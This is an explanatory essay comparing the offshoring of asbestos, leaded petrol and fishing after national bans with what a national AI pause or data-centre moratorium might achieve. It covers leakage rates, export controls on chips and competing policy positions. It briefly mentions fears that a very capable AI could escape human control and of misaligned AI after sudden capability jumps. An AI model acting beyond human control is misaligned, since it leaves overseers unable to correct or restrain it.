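# Offshoring of Hazardous Industries after National Bans, and What It Implies for a National AI Pause

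## What can move abroad when a country bans an industry

The offshoring of hazardous industry is the movement of production, sales or investment from a country that restricts a dangerous activity to one that does not. It became a public concern in the 1970s, when the United States and several European countries began to enforce limits on toxic dust and fumes at work and on pollution outside the factory. Companies had threatened to relocate long before then. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* (Castleman, 2016) recounts that in 1935, companies that disliked a New York workers' compensation law threatened to move to other states and won a weaker law. By the 1970s the discussion had shifted to other countries, and firms that opposed regulation warned that unregulated foreign competitors would ruin them.

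Critics of proposals to halt AI development in a single country warn that the work would continue elsewhere, perhaps under weaker rules, and that the country would give up an industry for nothing. Bans on other industries are the obvious way to test this claim, but "it moved abroad" can describe at least five different events, and not all of them count against a ban.

### Five events that pass for offshoring

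Factories can move abroad. Amatex, an American maker of asbestos textiles, escaped US regulation by shifting production just across the border to Mexico. Castleman also cites Kawasaki Steel of Japan, which in the mid-1970s built a plant on the Philippine island of Mindanao for the very dirty process of preparing iron ore for its furnaces. A Manila newspaper reported that the plant could not be built in Japan because of pollution concerns. Economists use the term "pollution haven" for a country that attracts industry because its rules are weaker.

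A company can also keep its factories where they are and redirect its sales, as American cigarette makers did when they sought new smokers in Asia while smoking declined at home.

Sometimes nothing moves, and people in other countries keep using a product that one country has banned, which is called persistence. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in 1973 and finished banning it for passenger cars in 1996, but Algeria used up its last stocks only in July 2021, according to Michigan Public's *The World Has Finally Stopped Using Leaded Gasoline*. Algerian drivers had been using leaded petrol all along, so the American ban did not lead them to take it up.

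When a firm leaves an industry, foreign competitors can expand to replace it. The French company Saint-Gobain, the last global asbestos producer, decided in 1999 to sell its Brazilian mine. The remaining industry consists mostly of national companies. According to Castleman, their owners either stayed in the business or entered it when the multinationals left.

A country can also export products, waste and used equipment that it has banned at home. Castleman lists the export of banned asbestos products among the industry's many documented practices.

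Displacement, the wider term that covers most of these cases, means any rise in activity abroad that the restriction at home causes, whoever carries it out. If a Brazilian firm buys a French firm's mine and digs more than the French firm would have, that is displacement, even though the buyer never had a plant in France. Persistence is not displacement, since the ban caused no rise. These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Castleman points out that global corporations now work through separate suppliers, contractors and licensees, so a plant that a local entrepreneur applies to build may exist only because of a foreign corporation's orders. Such a plant is formally a competitor's expansion, but it is closer to relocation.

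### The leakage rate

Climate economists have the most developed way of measuring displacement. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries acting to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. The leakage rate for any other activity can be defined the same way, as the rise abroad that a restriction causes divided by the fall at home.

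If a ban removes 100 units of production at home and causes 30 units to appear abroad, leakage is 30% and world production falls by 70 units. But production is usually only a proxy for harm, and a unit made abroad may do more damage than the unit it replaces. If each foreign unit does twice the harm, the 30 units do as much damage as 60 domestic ones, so 60% of the harm has leaked and total harm falls by the equivalent of only 40 domestic units. The newer definition in the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* suits this way of counting because it no longer defines leakage as a fraction and refers to the displacement of the environmental impact itself.

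| Fall at home | Rise abroad | Harm per unit abroad (home = 1) | Leakage of production | Leakage of harm | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 30% | 30% | −70 |
| 100 | 30 | 2 | 30% | 60% | −40 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 2 | 80% | 160% | +60 |

When leakage of harm exceeds 100%, the ban increases the worldwide damage it was meant to prevent. If foreign production is twice as harmful per unit, this happens once more than half of the production has moved abroad.

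In *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, Chan and Pan write that total harm from a fishery rises if the harm rate abroad times the increase in production there exceeds the harm rate at home times the decrease in production at home. They split the foreign harm into a part from extra production and a part from dirtier production. In the second row of the table, each part is 30. The split is useful because the part from dirtier production disappears if foreign producers adopt the home country's methods, even if no production returns.

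Leakage can happen even if no firm relocates. The IPCC describes two routes. In one, costs rise at home and production shifts to places with laxer rules. In the other, countries with climate policies buy less fuel, the world price falls, and other countries burn more. Because of this price effect, a country that seems to have merely continued its existing use may be using more than it otherwise would have.

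An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies and in heavy-emission sectors such as basic metals. These rates are modest, but they come from climate policies of varying strictness, most of which raise a producer's costs without closing it down, as a ban would. Larger policy differences between countries could, in theory, produce much more leakage. In TU Dresden's *When national climate policy leads to a migration of CO2 emissions* (2025), the economist Simon Bolz describes a model in which the most productive companies respond to a carbon tax by moving their dirtier stages of production abroad. Wages there rise, cutting emissions becomes expensive relative to polluting,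 and the outsourced work gets dirtier. In the model, small tax differences still reduce global emissions, while large ones can push leakage past 100%, which raises global emissions. Even if the model's details are wrong, leakage rates measured under mild policies may not hold under severe ones.

### What would have happened anyway

Most of the difficulty in identifying leakage is establishing that the ban caused it. Growth abroad after a ban is displacement only if it would not have happened without the ban. Poor countries were industrialising in the 1970s regardless of what the US Congress did. Castleman, a critic of the companies, judges that most of the new industry there was ordinary global expansion, and that large "runaway" shifts occurred in relatively few cases: asbestos textiles, benzidine dyes, and the recovery of arsenic from copper smelting.

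Even with good data, it can be hard to establish what a ban caused abroad, as the closure of a small American fishery shows. After a federal court order to protect sea turtles, regulators closed the Hawaii longline swordfish fishery from April 2001 to March 2004. Longlines, which carry baited hooks over many kilometres, also catch turtles, and most studies found that foreign fleets caught more turtles for the same fishing effort than the Hawaiian boats did. The closure left much of the American demand for swordfish in place, and most of the swordfish Americans ate was imported. Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2008), in *Unintended Consequences*, estimated that the closure led to 2,882 additional turtle interactions, meaning turtles hooked or entangled. The Hawaii Longline Association, an industry body, funded the research.

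Chan and Pan looked at catches in the North and Central Pacific. During the closure, the American catch there fell by about 2,800 tonnes a year and the foreign catch rose by about 5,500. These changes alone would imply a leakage rate near 200%. But foreign catches had already been growing by about 617 tonnes a year since 1991. Four years of that growth account for roughly 2,500 tonnes of the increase, leaving about 3,000, close to the 2,800 lost. Chan and Pan's regression, which compared American catches with the foreign fleets' departures from their earlier trend, gave nearly the same result. Each tonne the Americans did not catch was associated with 1.01 more tonnes caught by foreign fleets. Because those fleets kill more turtles per tonne of fish, one-for-one replacement means more turtle deaths.

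Scorse, Richards and King (2017), in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, reply that this is only a correlation. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, funded an earlier version of their paper, so both sides had interested backers. They point out that Spain greatly expanded its Pacific catch in those years with $2.39 billion in Spanish and EU subsidies between 2000 and 2006, and while mad cow disease was driving European shoppers from beef to fish. That objection applies mainly to Rausser and colleagues, who placed the effect in the eastern Pacific, where the Spanish boats fish, since Chan and Pan's data do not include Spain. For the western and central Pacific, Scorse and colleagues argue that only Taiwan and the Philippines landed more swordfish during the closure, Taiwan largely as a by-product of its growing tuna fleets and the Philippines mostly with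 hand lines.

They also say that foreign catches should have dropped once Hawaii's fishery reopened, and did not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because foreign fleets had little reason to cut back. By Chan and Pan's figures, the total American catch in the Pacific averaged 2,047 tonnes a year during the closure and 2,010 in the four years after it, because losses elsewhere on the US coast cancelled out Hawaii's partial recovery.

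Chan and Pan's own description of the trend is a better reason for doubt. Foreign catches grew 12% a year from 1997 to 2000 and 10% a year during the closure, so a baseline set at the late-1990s pace, instead of a straight line through the whole decade, would show no displacement. They fitted that line to ten annual observations. The closure probably did shift some fishing to other fleets, since rivals were already fishing the same high seas, but we can't tell from these data whether it shifted a little or all of it.

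### Harm that stays and harm that travels

Whether leakage defeats a ban also depends on where the harm occurs. Asbestos dust injures the people who breathe it, and lead from exhaust pipes settles near the road. Rob de Jong, who led the UN Environment Programme's campaign against leaded petrol, told NPR that a "two-track" approach had been possible with lead, in which rich countries cleaned up their own air decades before the rest of the world and could ignore the pollution that continued elsewhere. He said the same approach will not work for climate change because a country that cleans up its own cars still suffers the effects of everyone else's.

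In the earlier example, a ban removes 100 units at home and adds 30 abroad. If the harm is local, people at home get the full benefit of removing the 100 units, and people abroad bear the harm from the added 30. Even at 100% leakage, the ban does what its own voters asked of it, but by moving the harm to other people. That is a serious moral objection, but it doesn't make the ban futile. If the harm crosses borders, people at home keep only part of the gain, and at 100% leakage of harm they keep none.

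AI's physical infrastructure does local harm. A large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling, according to The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, and residents near planned sites complain of noise and higher electricity bills. Moving the data centre abroad solves these problems for them. The gravest fears about AI, however, concern global harm. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents a halt to data-centre construction as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Those who fear that a very capable AI system could escape human control, or give someone the means to cause a catastrophe, believe it would endanger every country wherever it was built. For that risk, the comparison with climate change is the right one, and leakage directly reduces what a national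 pause can achieve.

### What a pause on AI would stop

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model from data. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, compute is one of the main drivers of AI progress, along with better algorithms and larger datasets, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown exponentially since 2012. "Pause" can mean a halt at any of three points in this process.

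A data-centre moratorium stops new building but leaves existing sites running. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would halt construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. On 17 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, a group of House Democrats and members-elect urged its passage. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of strain on the electricity grid and dirtier air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Under such a law, companies could keep training models with the compute they already have.

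A training pause is a legal halt to training models above some threshold of capability or compute. The best-known proposal, a 2023 open letter, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The Senate bill's supporters quote that letter in their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), although the bill would halt data center construction, not training.

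A release control lets developers build and train but keeps the finished product off the market until a regulator has examined it. The legislation also includes this kind of control. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9442 (119th) Bill Overview*, the House version would lift the moratorium only once Congress had required federal review of AI products before sale, among other conditions.

The bill's sponsors evidently had leakage in mind. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* describes a clause under which the Commerce Department would forbid the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable rules. This export control targets both relocation and foreign competitors.

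How a company responds to a halt depends on what the halt forbids. A company that may not build at home can look for a site abroad, much as Amatex did. One that may not train at home might rent computers in another country while its engineers stay where they are, an option asbestos mills did not have. One that may not release a model at home might sell it elsewhere, as the cigarette makers did with their product. Under any of these halts, a foreign rival might keep to its existing schedule (persistence) or speed up because the American firms have stopped (displacement). For the first year or two, an outside observer might not be able to tell which is happening.

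## Four positions on what a national ban achieves

Displacement is hard to distinguish from growth that would have happened anyway, so people draw different lessons from the same bans. Some think that the harm moves abroad and that a national ban therefore defeats itself. Others agree that the harm moves but conclude that the ban must be international. A third group thinks national bans mostly hold and often spread to other countries, and a fourth would restrict an industry's essential inputs. All four positions predate the debate over AI and have reappeared in it.

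### The harm moves, so a national ban defeats itself

The companies that complained of unregulated foreign competitors in the 1970s made this argument. If those competitors protect their workers less, a strict country loses an industry and the world becomes no safer. American states had acted on similar reasoning for decades. According to Castleman, some states put exposure limits for toxic substances in their legal codes but never enforced them, because enforcement cost money and they did not want to lose industries and jobs. A government that leaves a limit unenforced for fear of losing an industry cannot learn whether the industry would have left.

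Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) applied the argument to AI. She wrote it for a debate series on the Effective Altruism Forum, six months after the open letter that called for a pause. She argues that an ideal pause would bind every government with some prospect of building powerful AI. She thinks that is very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. The pause that governments might adopt would cover one or more Western countries, while AI kept improving elsewhere.

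She expects the work to move abroad. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would use training hardware abroad, and the researchers least concerned with safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they could.

Belrose assumes that progress in the other countries would continue "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace", not that all AI development would move abroad. On her account, a pause could therefore slow AI progress worldwide and still make the world more dangerous. This is partly because she expects foreign developers to be less careful, so each unit of activity abroad would do more harm. The rest of her reasoning concerns what happens when the pause ends, which a leakage rate does not measure.

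Most pause proposals do not restrict the development of better chips. Belrose cites a doubling every 2.5 years in the computing power that a given sum of money buys. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, and AI capabilities would jump, leaving researchers little time to find and correct faults in the new systems. Belrose attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, to sudden jumps of this kind.

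This argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. At the same rate of improvement, chips become only about 15% better value in the six months that the open letter requested, but about 74% better in two years. Belrose also expects foreign progress to put growing pressure on the pausing countries to resume, and the sooner they resumed, the smaller the jump would be.

Her predictions are also hard to reconcile. She assumes that governments would leave chips out of a pause because chips have many ordinary uses, and also that pausing countries might be tempted to go to war with countries that continued. A government prepared to risk war over AI would probably try to cut off the supply of chips first.

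Defenders of a national pause sometimes describe it as a stop-gap until governments agree on international rules. In the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap does not mean a global pause will follow, and that advocates must ask whether, if none does, a national pause would be worse than no pause. She also opposes a global pause, because she fears any world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

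American critics of data-centre moratoria in 2026 worried mostly about China. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that the Sanders bill "might as well be called the 'Hand China the Lead on AI Act'". John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, called the moratorium "China First" and wrote that America must build "the emerging chassis of AI" (Fox News, *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal as 'China First'*). Fetterman also agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, a Republican, who had compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" (Fortune, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction*, 2026). When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted data-centre construction across the state for a year in July, Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett, *New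 York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*, 2026).

China could gain in this sense without any leakage. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies built exactly what they had already planned, China's relative position would improve. Total AI development would also fall, which is what people who fear a global catastrophe want. Fetterman and Thierer are concerned with who leads, so someone could accept their prediction and still favour a moratorium.

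Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, predicts that data centre construction would move elsewhere. In a podcast quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hochul's Halt of Data Center Construction in New York* (2026), he said that data centres are "going to get built" somewhere, and that Americans could end up paying foreign countries to use them. Taken literally, this is a prediction of a 100% leakage rate. New York's halt will be a poor test of it, because a company that cannot build there can go to another state instead of abroad.

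### The harm moves, so the ban must be international

Campaigners against asbestos start from the same observation as the companies. By the time Castleman wrote, more than 50 countries had banned asbestos, but world consumption had stayed at about two million tonnes a year since 2000 because other countries were using more. The World Health Organization has called for a global ban on all forms of asbestos and estimates that exposure at work kills more than 107,000 people a year. Castleman, who testifies in asbestos victims' lawsuits against companies, also supports a global ban.

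He wants each country to resist the industry's lobbying and stop building with asbestos without waiting for the others, so the worldwide ban he has in mind would consist of many national ones. This makes sense for a harm that stays in the country where it occurs. International rule-making also had a poor record in this field. Castleman reports that the United Nations Centre on Transnational Corporations, which ran from 1974 to 1992, tried and failed to develop a code of practice for global companies.

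For AI, Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that the world should ban superintelligence by agreement and that the United States should not ban data centres on its own. They wrote the 2026 essay for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, by which they mean AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity as a whole. They give several reasons why a halt to American data-centre construction would not prevent it:

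- Companies would put the money into better algorithms and keep using the data centres they already have. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally. An equivalent model now costs about $73.
- Companies could build in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates or China. The essay repeats a *New Yorker* report that in OpenAI's early days its president, Greg Brockman, suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war.
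- Chinese companies would carry on regardless. Alibaba, for one, openly pursues superintelligence.

In the terms used for other industries, only the second of these is offshoring. Improving algorithms at home gets around the ban without involving a foreign country, and Alibaba's work counts as persistence.

Leahy and Alfour also call a data-centre ban "unilateral disarmament", because data centres and present-day AI systems have military, scientific and commercial uses. A country that gave them up alone would weaken itself and have to trust its rivals to follow. Leahy and Alfour propose an agreement whose obligations start only after a "critical mass" of countries has joined, so a government could sign early without giving anything up until then. Once it took effect, members would monitor one another and punish violators with measures such as export controls, sanctions and tariffs.

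They do not say how many countries would be enough, or which. For AI, which countries join matters more than how many, because an agreement among a hundred countries that left out the United States or China would restrain very little. Another drawback of the design is that AI companies can keep building the technology the agreement is meant to prevent until the critical mass is reached.

They see superintelligence itself differently and support national bans on building it. They believe that nobody could control such a system and that it would threaten the country that built it, so a country that renounced it alone would give up nothing of value. Castleman's advice to individual governments rests on similar grounds, that going first is reasonable when the ban protects the country that adopts it.

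Other groups also want an agreement between the leading powers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while leaving existing AI applications in use. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two governments distrust each other. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

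The heads of some AI companies have made similar conditional offers. The findings in the Sanders bill before the U.S. Congress quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders does not rely on a national halt alone. When reporters asked him whether a moratorium would give China an advantage, he replied that the leaders of the two countries should sit down together, according to Fox News.

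Belrose and ControlAI therefore agree that a halt in one country would send some of the work abroad and leave foreign rivals free to continue. Belrose concludes that nobody should push for a pause, while ControlAI concludes that governments should negotiate a prohibition that binds them all. They disagree about whether governments can reach such an agreement, and whether the power needed to enforce it would be worse than the danger. But if work rarely moves after a ban, both arguments are much weaker.

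### National bans mostly hold and often spread

A restriction can also change what happens in countries that never adopted it. In *The Brussels Effect*, Anu Bradford (2012) gave that name to the European Union's power to set standards for the rest of the world without a treaty. Companies must meet EU rules to sell in the EU, and few global companies can afford to leave one of the largest and richest consumer markets. Many then find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere than to run two systems. Governments elsewhere may also copy the rules, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) called regulatory power "one of the few areas where unilateralism still works".

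Bradford's theory sets five conditions. The country or bloc needs a large consumer market, capable regulators and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, and companies must find it impractical to treat markets differently. She points out that capital can leave when regulation becomes burdensome, while consumers cannot.

A ban on selling a hazardous product applies to every company that sells in the country, wherever its factory is. A limit on dust inside a factory applies only to factories in that country, and Amatex escaped the American limit by moving to Mexico. The Brussels effect is therefore a reason to expect product bans to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect production rules to spread.

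Even for products, market pressure spreads a stricter standard only if companies find it worthwhile to sell the same thing everywhere. Castleman reports that asbestos companies sold products without warning labels in some countries after they had begun putting warnings on the same products in others. Omitting a label costs almost nothing, so companies followed the stricter standard only where the law required it. Asbestos bans did spread to more than 50 countries, but Castleman credits social movements, which work differently from market pressure.

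A separate argument is that each ban moves customers from the dangerous product to safer substitutes, whose makers' costs fall as they produce more, making a ban cheaper for the next country. Castleman describes this mechanism for corporate purchasing. Unilever, Dow and ICI all announced that they would not use asbestos in new buildings, and he argues that publishing the texts of these policies would raise demand for safer roofing, lower its price and strengthen the case for national bans.

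But the price effect that the IPCC describes for fuel works in the opposite direction, because a ban can make the banned product cheaper in other countries. Whether a ban speeds up or slows abandonment elsewhere depends on whether the price of the substitute or the price of the banned product falls faster, and this may well differ from one industry to another.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to offer some EU-compliant AI products outside the EU too, because a separate version could mean changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two systems. They thought this was likely for medical devices, for example, and less likely for systems that judge creditworthiness, whose markets tend to be more regional. They also expected some other governments to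 copy parts of the law, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States.

Some opponents of AI regulation also believe in the Brussels effect. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer warned that American AI companies risked being squeezed between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local rules. This is compatible with his prediction that a data-centre moratorium would help China, because European rules reach American companies through customers who stay in Europe, while investors can build data centres elsewhere.

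None of this helps a training pause much, because developers would have no compliant new product to sell. Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies are more willing to leave a market if its rules damage their products enough to reduce demand, and a ban is the extreme case. A release control fits the theory better, because a developer who wanted American customers would have to submit a model for review and might then sell the approved version everywhere instead of maintaining two.

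Restrictions on data centres have at least spread within the United States. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the bill's House sponsor, said when announcing it that more than 100 communities in 12 states had already enacted local moratoria, according to Reason. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, however, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge expects copycat laws in Democratic-leaning areas to push data centres towards places with looser regulation.

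People who expect a national AI pause to hold can also argue that AI companies could not leave the country. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the president could use existing powers to stop a company from moving its chips and money abroad.

### Whoever controls the inputs can make a restriction hold

The remaining position gives less weight to where an industry operates. If the industry depends on an input that only a few suppliers can provide, whoever controls those suppliers can restrict it in every country. A company that moved abroad to escape a rule still could not get that input.

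Nuclear weapons are the older example. Asterisk's article attributes the relative success of non-proliferation to weapons programmes' need for rare materials and to other points where governments can block supply. The asbestos trade shows that such a bottleneck helps regulators only if the people who control it want the restriction. Castleman names Russia and Kazakhstan as the main countries that mine asbestos and invest in the industry abroad, so the supply is fairly concentrated. But governments close to the industry have repeatedly blocked even a treaty requirement to warn importing countries about chrysotile, the only type still traded internationally.

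For AI, the input is advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would limit the spread of advanced chips and build on existing export controls. The agreement would support an international agency that monitored national AI rules and brought them into line with one another. Under "Chips for Peace", a framework published by Lawfare, the United States and its democratic allies would use their lead in AI supply chains to establish new rules, and each would commit to regulating frontier AI at home.

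The export clause in the Sanders bill would use chips in a similar way, and it also covers hardware that one foreign country passes on to another. To qualify for exports, a country would have to match all the bill's domestic requirements, including review of AI products, union jobs at data centres and measures against job losses. Hardly any country would qualify on the day the bill took effect, and the United States itself would not. A narrower rule could allow exports of chips for running finished models and block only those suited to training new ones.

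Purser objects that this would use up American leverage on domestic priorities, many of which have nothing to do with AI safety. She thinks the US has leverage, at least over the most advanced chips, but that it is shrinking. She also thinks prolonged export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own supply. Land, electricity and cooling are available in many places, so she expects companies to build data centres elsewhere, as she says they did when Singapore paused new ones.

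A commenter on the Asterisk article disputes part of this, arguing that China is already trying as hard as it can to catch up in AI chips, so American leverage will erode whatever the United States does. On that view, the export controls do little harm, and they make the bill the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office is offering. The article and the commenter agree that the leverage exists now and will not last, which makes the timing of any pause important.

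Control over chips would also weaken one of Belrose's main predictions. The illegal laboratories she predicts would need hardware in countries that have not paused, and she assumes they could get it. If a few governments could withhold the chips, a country with weaker rules would have much less to offer these laboratories. ControlAI lists export controls among the penalties for breaking an international agreement, so its proposal also depends partly on control over chips.

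### The questions that divide them

Several of these disagreements concern fact, and evidence could narrow them:

1. After countries banned asbestos, did the bans cause the rise in use elsewhere, or were other countries simply building more?
2. When cigarette companies lost smokers at home, did they turn people in other countries into new smokers, or mainly take customers from local brands?
3. Did leaded petrol last decades longer outside rich countries because its makers pushed sales there, or because governments there were slow to act? Did the early bans make later ones easier?
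4. Across industries in general, how much production moves when one country tightens its rules?
5. Can a government that bans a product or process also stop companies from exporting it, and does it help to require the importing country's consent?
6. When governments restricted computing itself, through limits on data centres or chips, did the activity go elsewhere?
7. Could an AI company leave a country that had paused it, with its chips, staff and models?
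8. Do the few companies that make advanced chips give governments enough control to enforce a pause beyond their own borders, and for how long?
9. How soon would foreign developers reach the point where the paused companies had stopped, and would the pause itself speed them up?

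## How asbestos production and use shifted after national bans

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong, heat-resistant fibres. Manufacturers used it in fireproof cloth and brake linings, but mostly mixed it with cement to make cheap roofing sheets and pipes. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or cancer decades later. In 1983, Iceland became the first country to ban most forms of asbestos, according to *A Worn-Out Welcome* (Haynes, 2010), and dozens of others followed. Mining, manufacturing and the trade in raw fibre changed in very different ways after these restrictions.

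### Mines closed or stayed where they were

A company cannot move an ore body, so mining shifts only when it stops in one place and somebody else mines more in another. *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006), a US Geological Survey (USGS) history of the trade, counts about 25 countries that mined asbestos around 1977, when world output peaked at almost 4.8 million tonnes. The only certain producers in 2024 were Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil, according to the latest USGS summary, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), though Zimbabwe may have recovered some from old mine waste.

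Several of the countries that stopped or nearly stopped mining asbestos had depended on exports. South Africa mined 380,000 tonnes in 1977 and sold most of it abroad, largely to Japan and Europe. By 2003 it mined about 6,200 tonnes, and Virta lists the European bans among the reasons it lost customers. Cyprus and Swaziland, also dependent on exports, stopped mining altogether. In these cases a ban on using asbestos in one country reduced mining in another, which is the opposite of offshoring.

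Greece came closest to providing a replacement. A large mine opened there in 1981, as production declined elsewhere, and by 1993 it exported 95% of its fibre. It had repeated financial trouble and stopped mining in 1998.

### Some factories moved, but many had been there all along

Some companies moved asbestos manufacturing abroad. *The Double Standard in Industrial Hazards* (Castleman, 1984) uses "hazard export" for setting up a process in one country to serve customers in another where the law would not allow it. It describes Amatex's plants on the Mexican border and Deutsche Kap-Asbestwerke, which dismantled its asbestos textile factory in Hamburg and shipped it to Cape Town. The Hamburg factory met the German dust limit, but dust control used a third of its electricity, and its workers wanted the company to give up asbestos. South Africa had no limit on asbestos dust in factories. Explanations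 at the time also included cheaper imports from Spain, Yugoslavia and South Korea, so regulation was probably not the only cause of the move.

Importing asbestos products could have much the same effect as moving a factory abroad. West Germany's imports of these products more than doubled between 1973 and 1979 while its own industry declined. The asbestos workers' union sued a Dortmund firm for importing brake pads from South Korea, and a federal court ruled that the firm had done nothing wrong.

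Many of the worst plants, however, had not relocated from another country. Shree Digvijay Cement in Ahmedabad, India, made 50,000 tonnes of asbestos-cement pipe and sheet a year. The American company Johns-Manville had designed the plant and supervised its construction in the early 1960s, about a decade before the United States set dust rules for such factories. When Manville's engineers visited in 1977, they called the operation "just indescribably poor", and Castleman reports that nothing had changed four years later. In Bombay, Hindustan Ferodo, 74% owned by the British company Turner and Newall, made asbestos textiles and brake linings in visible clouds of dust. Managers did not tell workers when X-rays showed they had asbestosis.

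Castleman calls it a "double standard" when a company controls a hazard in some of its plants and tolerates it in others. A company can do this without relocating. Manville stopped making asbestos pipe and boiler insulation in the United States in 1973 and continued making it in Brazil until 1980 or 1981. Sometimes the country with the weaker controls was a rich one. Asbestos Corporation Ltd., for example, ran a far dustier operation in Quebec than in West Germany.

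*Product Stewardship or Bans?*, a 1988 conference paper by Castleman, reports dust counts that give some idea of the difference in harm. Government hygienists measured 216 to 418 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in one Indian plant, and Mexican researchers measured 54 among workers who sprayed asbestos. Brazil's legal limit in 1986 was 4, twenty times the American limit of 0.2. The Indian readings were more than a thousand times the American limit. Where production moved to such a plant, the leakage rate for harm would have been far higher than the rate for tonnage.

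But not much production moved abroad. Textiles were the only asbestos products among the few large "runaway" shifts that Castleman names, and by Virta's breakdown they averaged only about 2% of American asbestos use between 1965 and 2003. At that share, if every American asbestos textile mill had moved abroad in 1973, the peak year, about 16,000 of the 803,000 tonnes of asbestos used in the country would have gone with them.

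Asbestos textiles, like the benzidine dyes whose production also moved, are valuable enough per kilogram that a company can make them abroad and ship them back to the country that forced production out. In 1965 the British company ICI closed a plant that made a dye ingredient known to cause bladder cancer, and British imports of the ingredient rose. Britain banned benzidine and similar ingredients in 1967 but was still importing dyes made from benzidine in 1984. But asbestos cement is heavy and cheap, and most of it probably goes to building sites near the factory. According to Castleman, cement sheets and pipes account for over 90% of all asbestos use, so most of the industry had little reason to relocate to serve customers in countries with bans.

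Multinationals left the asbestos business in different ways. Manville, facing thousands of lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1982 and within a year had sold most of its asbestos mines and factories, many of them to former executives who kept them running. The Swiss Eternit Group agreed to remove asbestos from its cement sheets in Germany and Switzerland by 1990, and had already replaced it with plant fibres in Costa Rica and other Latin American countries. When Saint-Gobain decided to sell its mine in Brazil, it chose to convert its cement plant there to an asbestos-free product. Multinationals therefore spread asbestos substitutes as well as asbestos, and national companies took over much of the remaining asbestos business.

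### How far other countries made up for the fall

At first the decline in rich countries hardly affected the world total. American consumption fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 246,000 in 1982, and British consumption halved between 1975 and 1982. The world was still using 4.3 to 4.7 million tonnes a year when Iceland adopted its ban. Castleman wrote in 1988 that growth in developing countries had offset the industrial countries' losses over the previous ten years.

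Virta's regional figures only partly support that. Asia and the Middle East used 1.07 million tonnes in 1980 and 976,000 in 1990, because declines in countries such as Japan outweighed growth in India, Indonesia and Thailand. The Soviet Union did more to sustain the world total. Its consumption grew by more than a million tonnes between 1960 and 1980, mostly to meet domestic construction demand, and stayed near its 1980 level until 1990.

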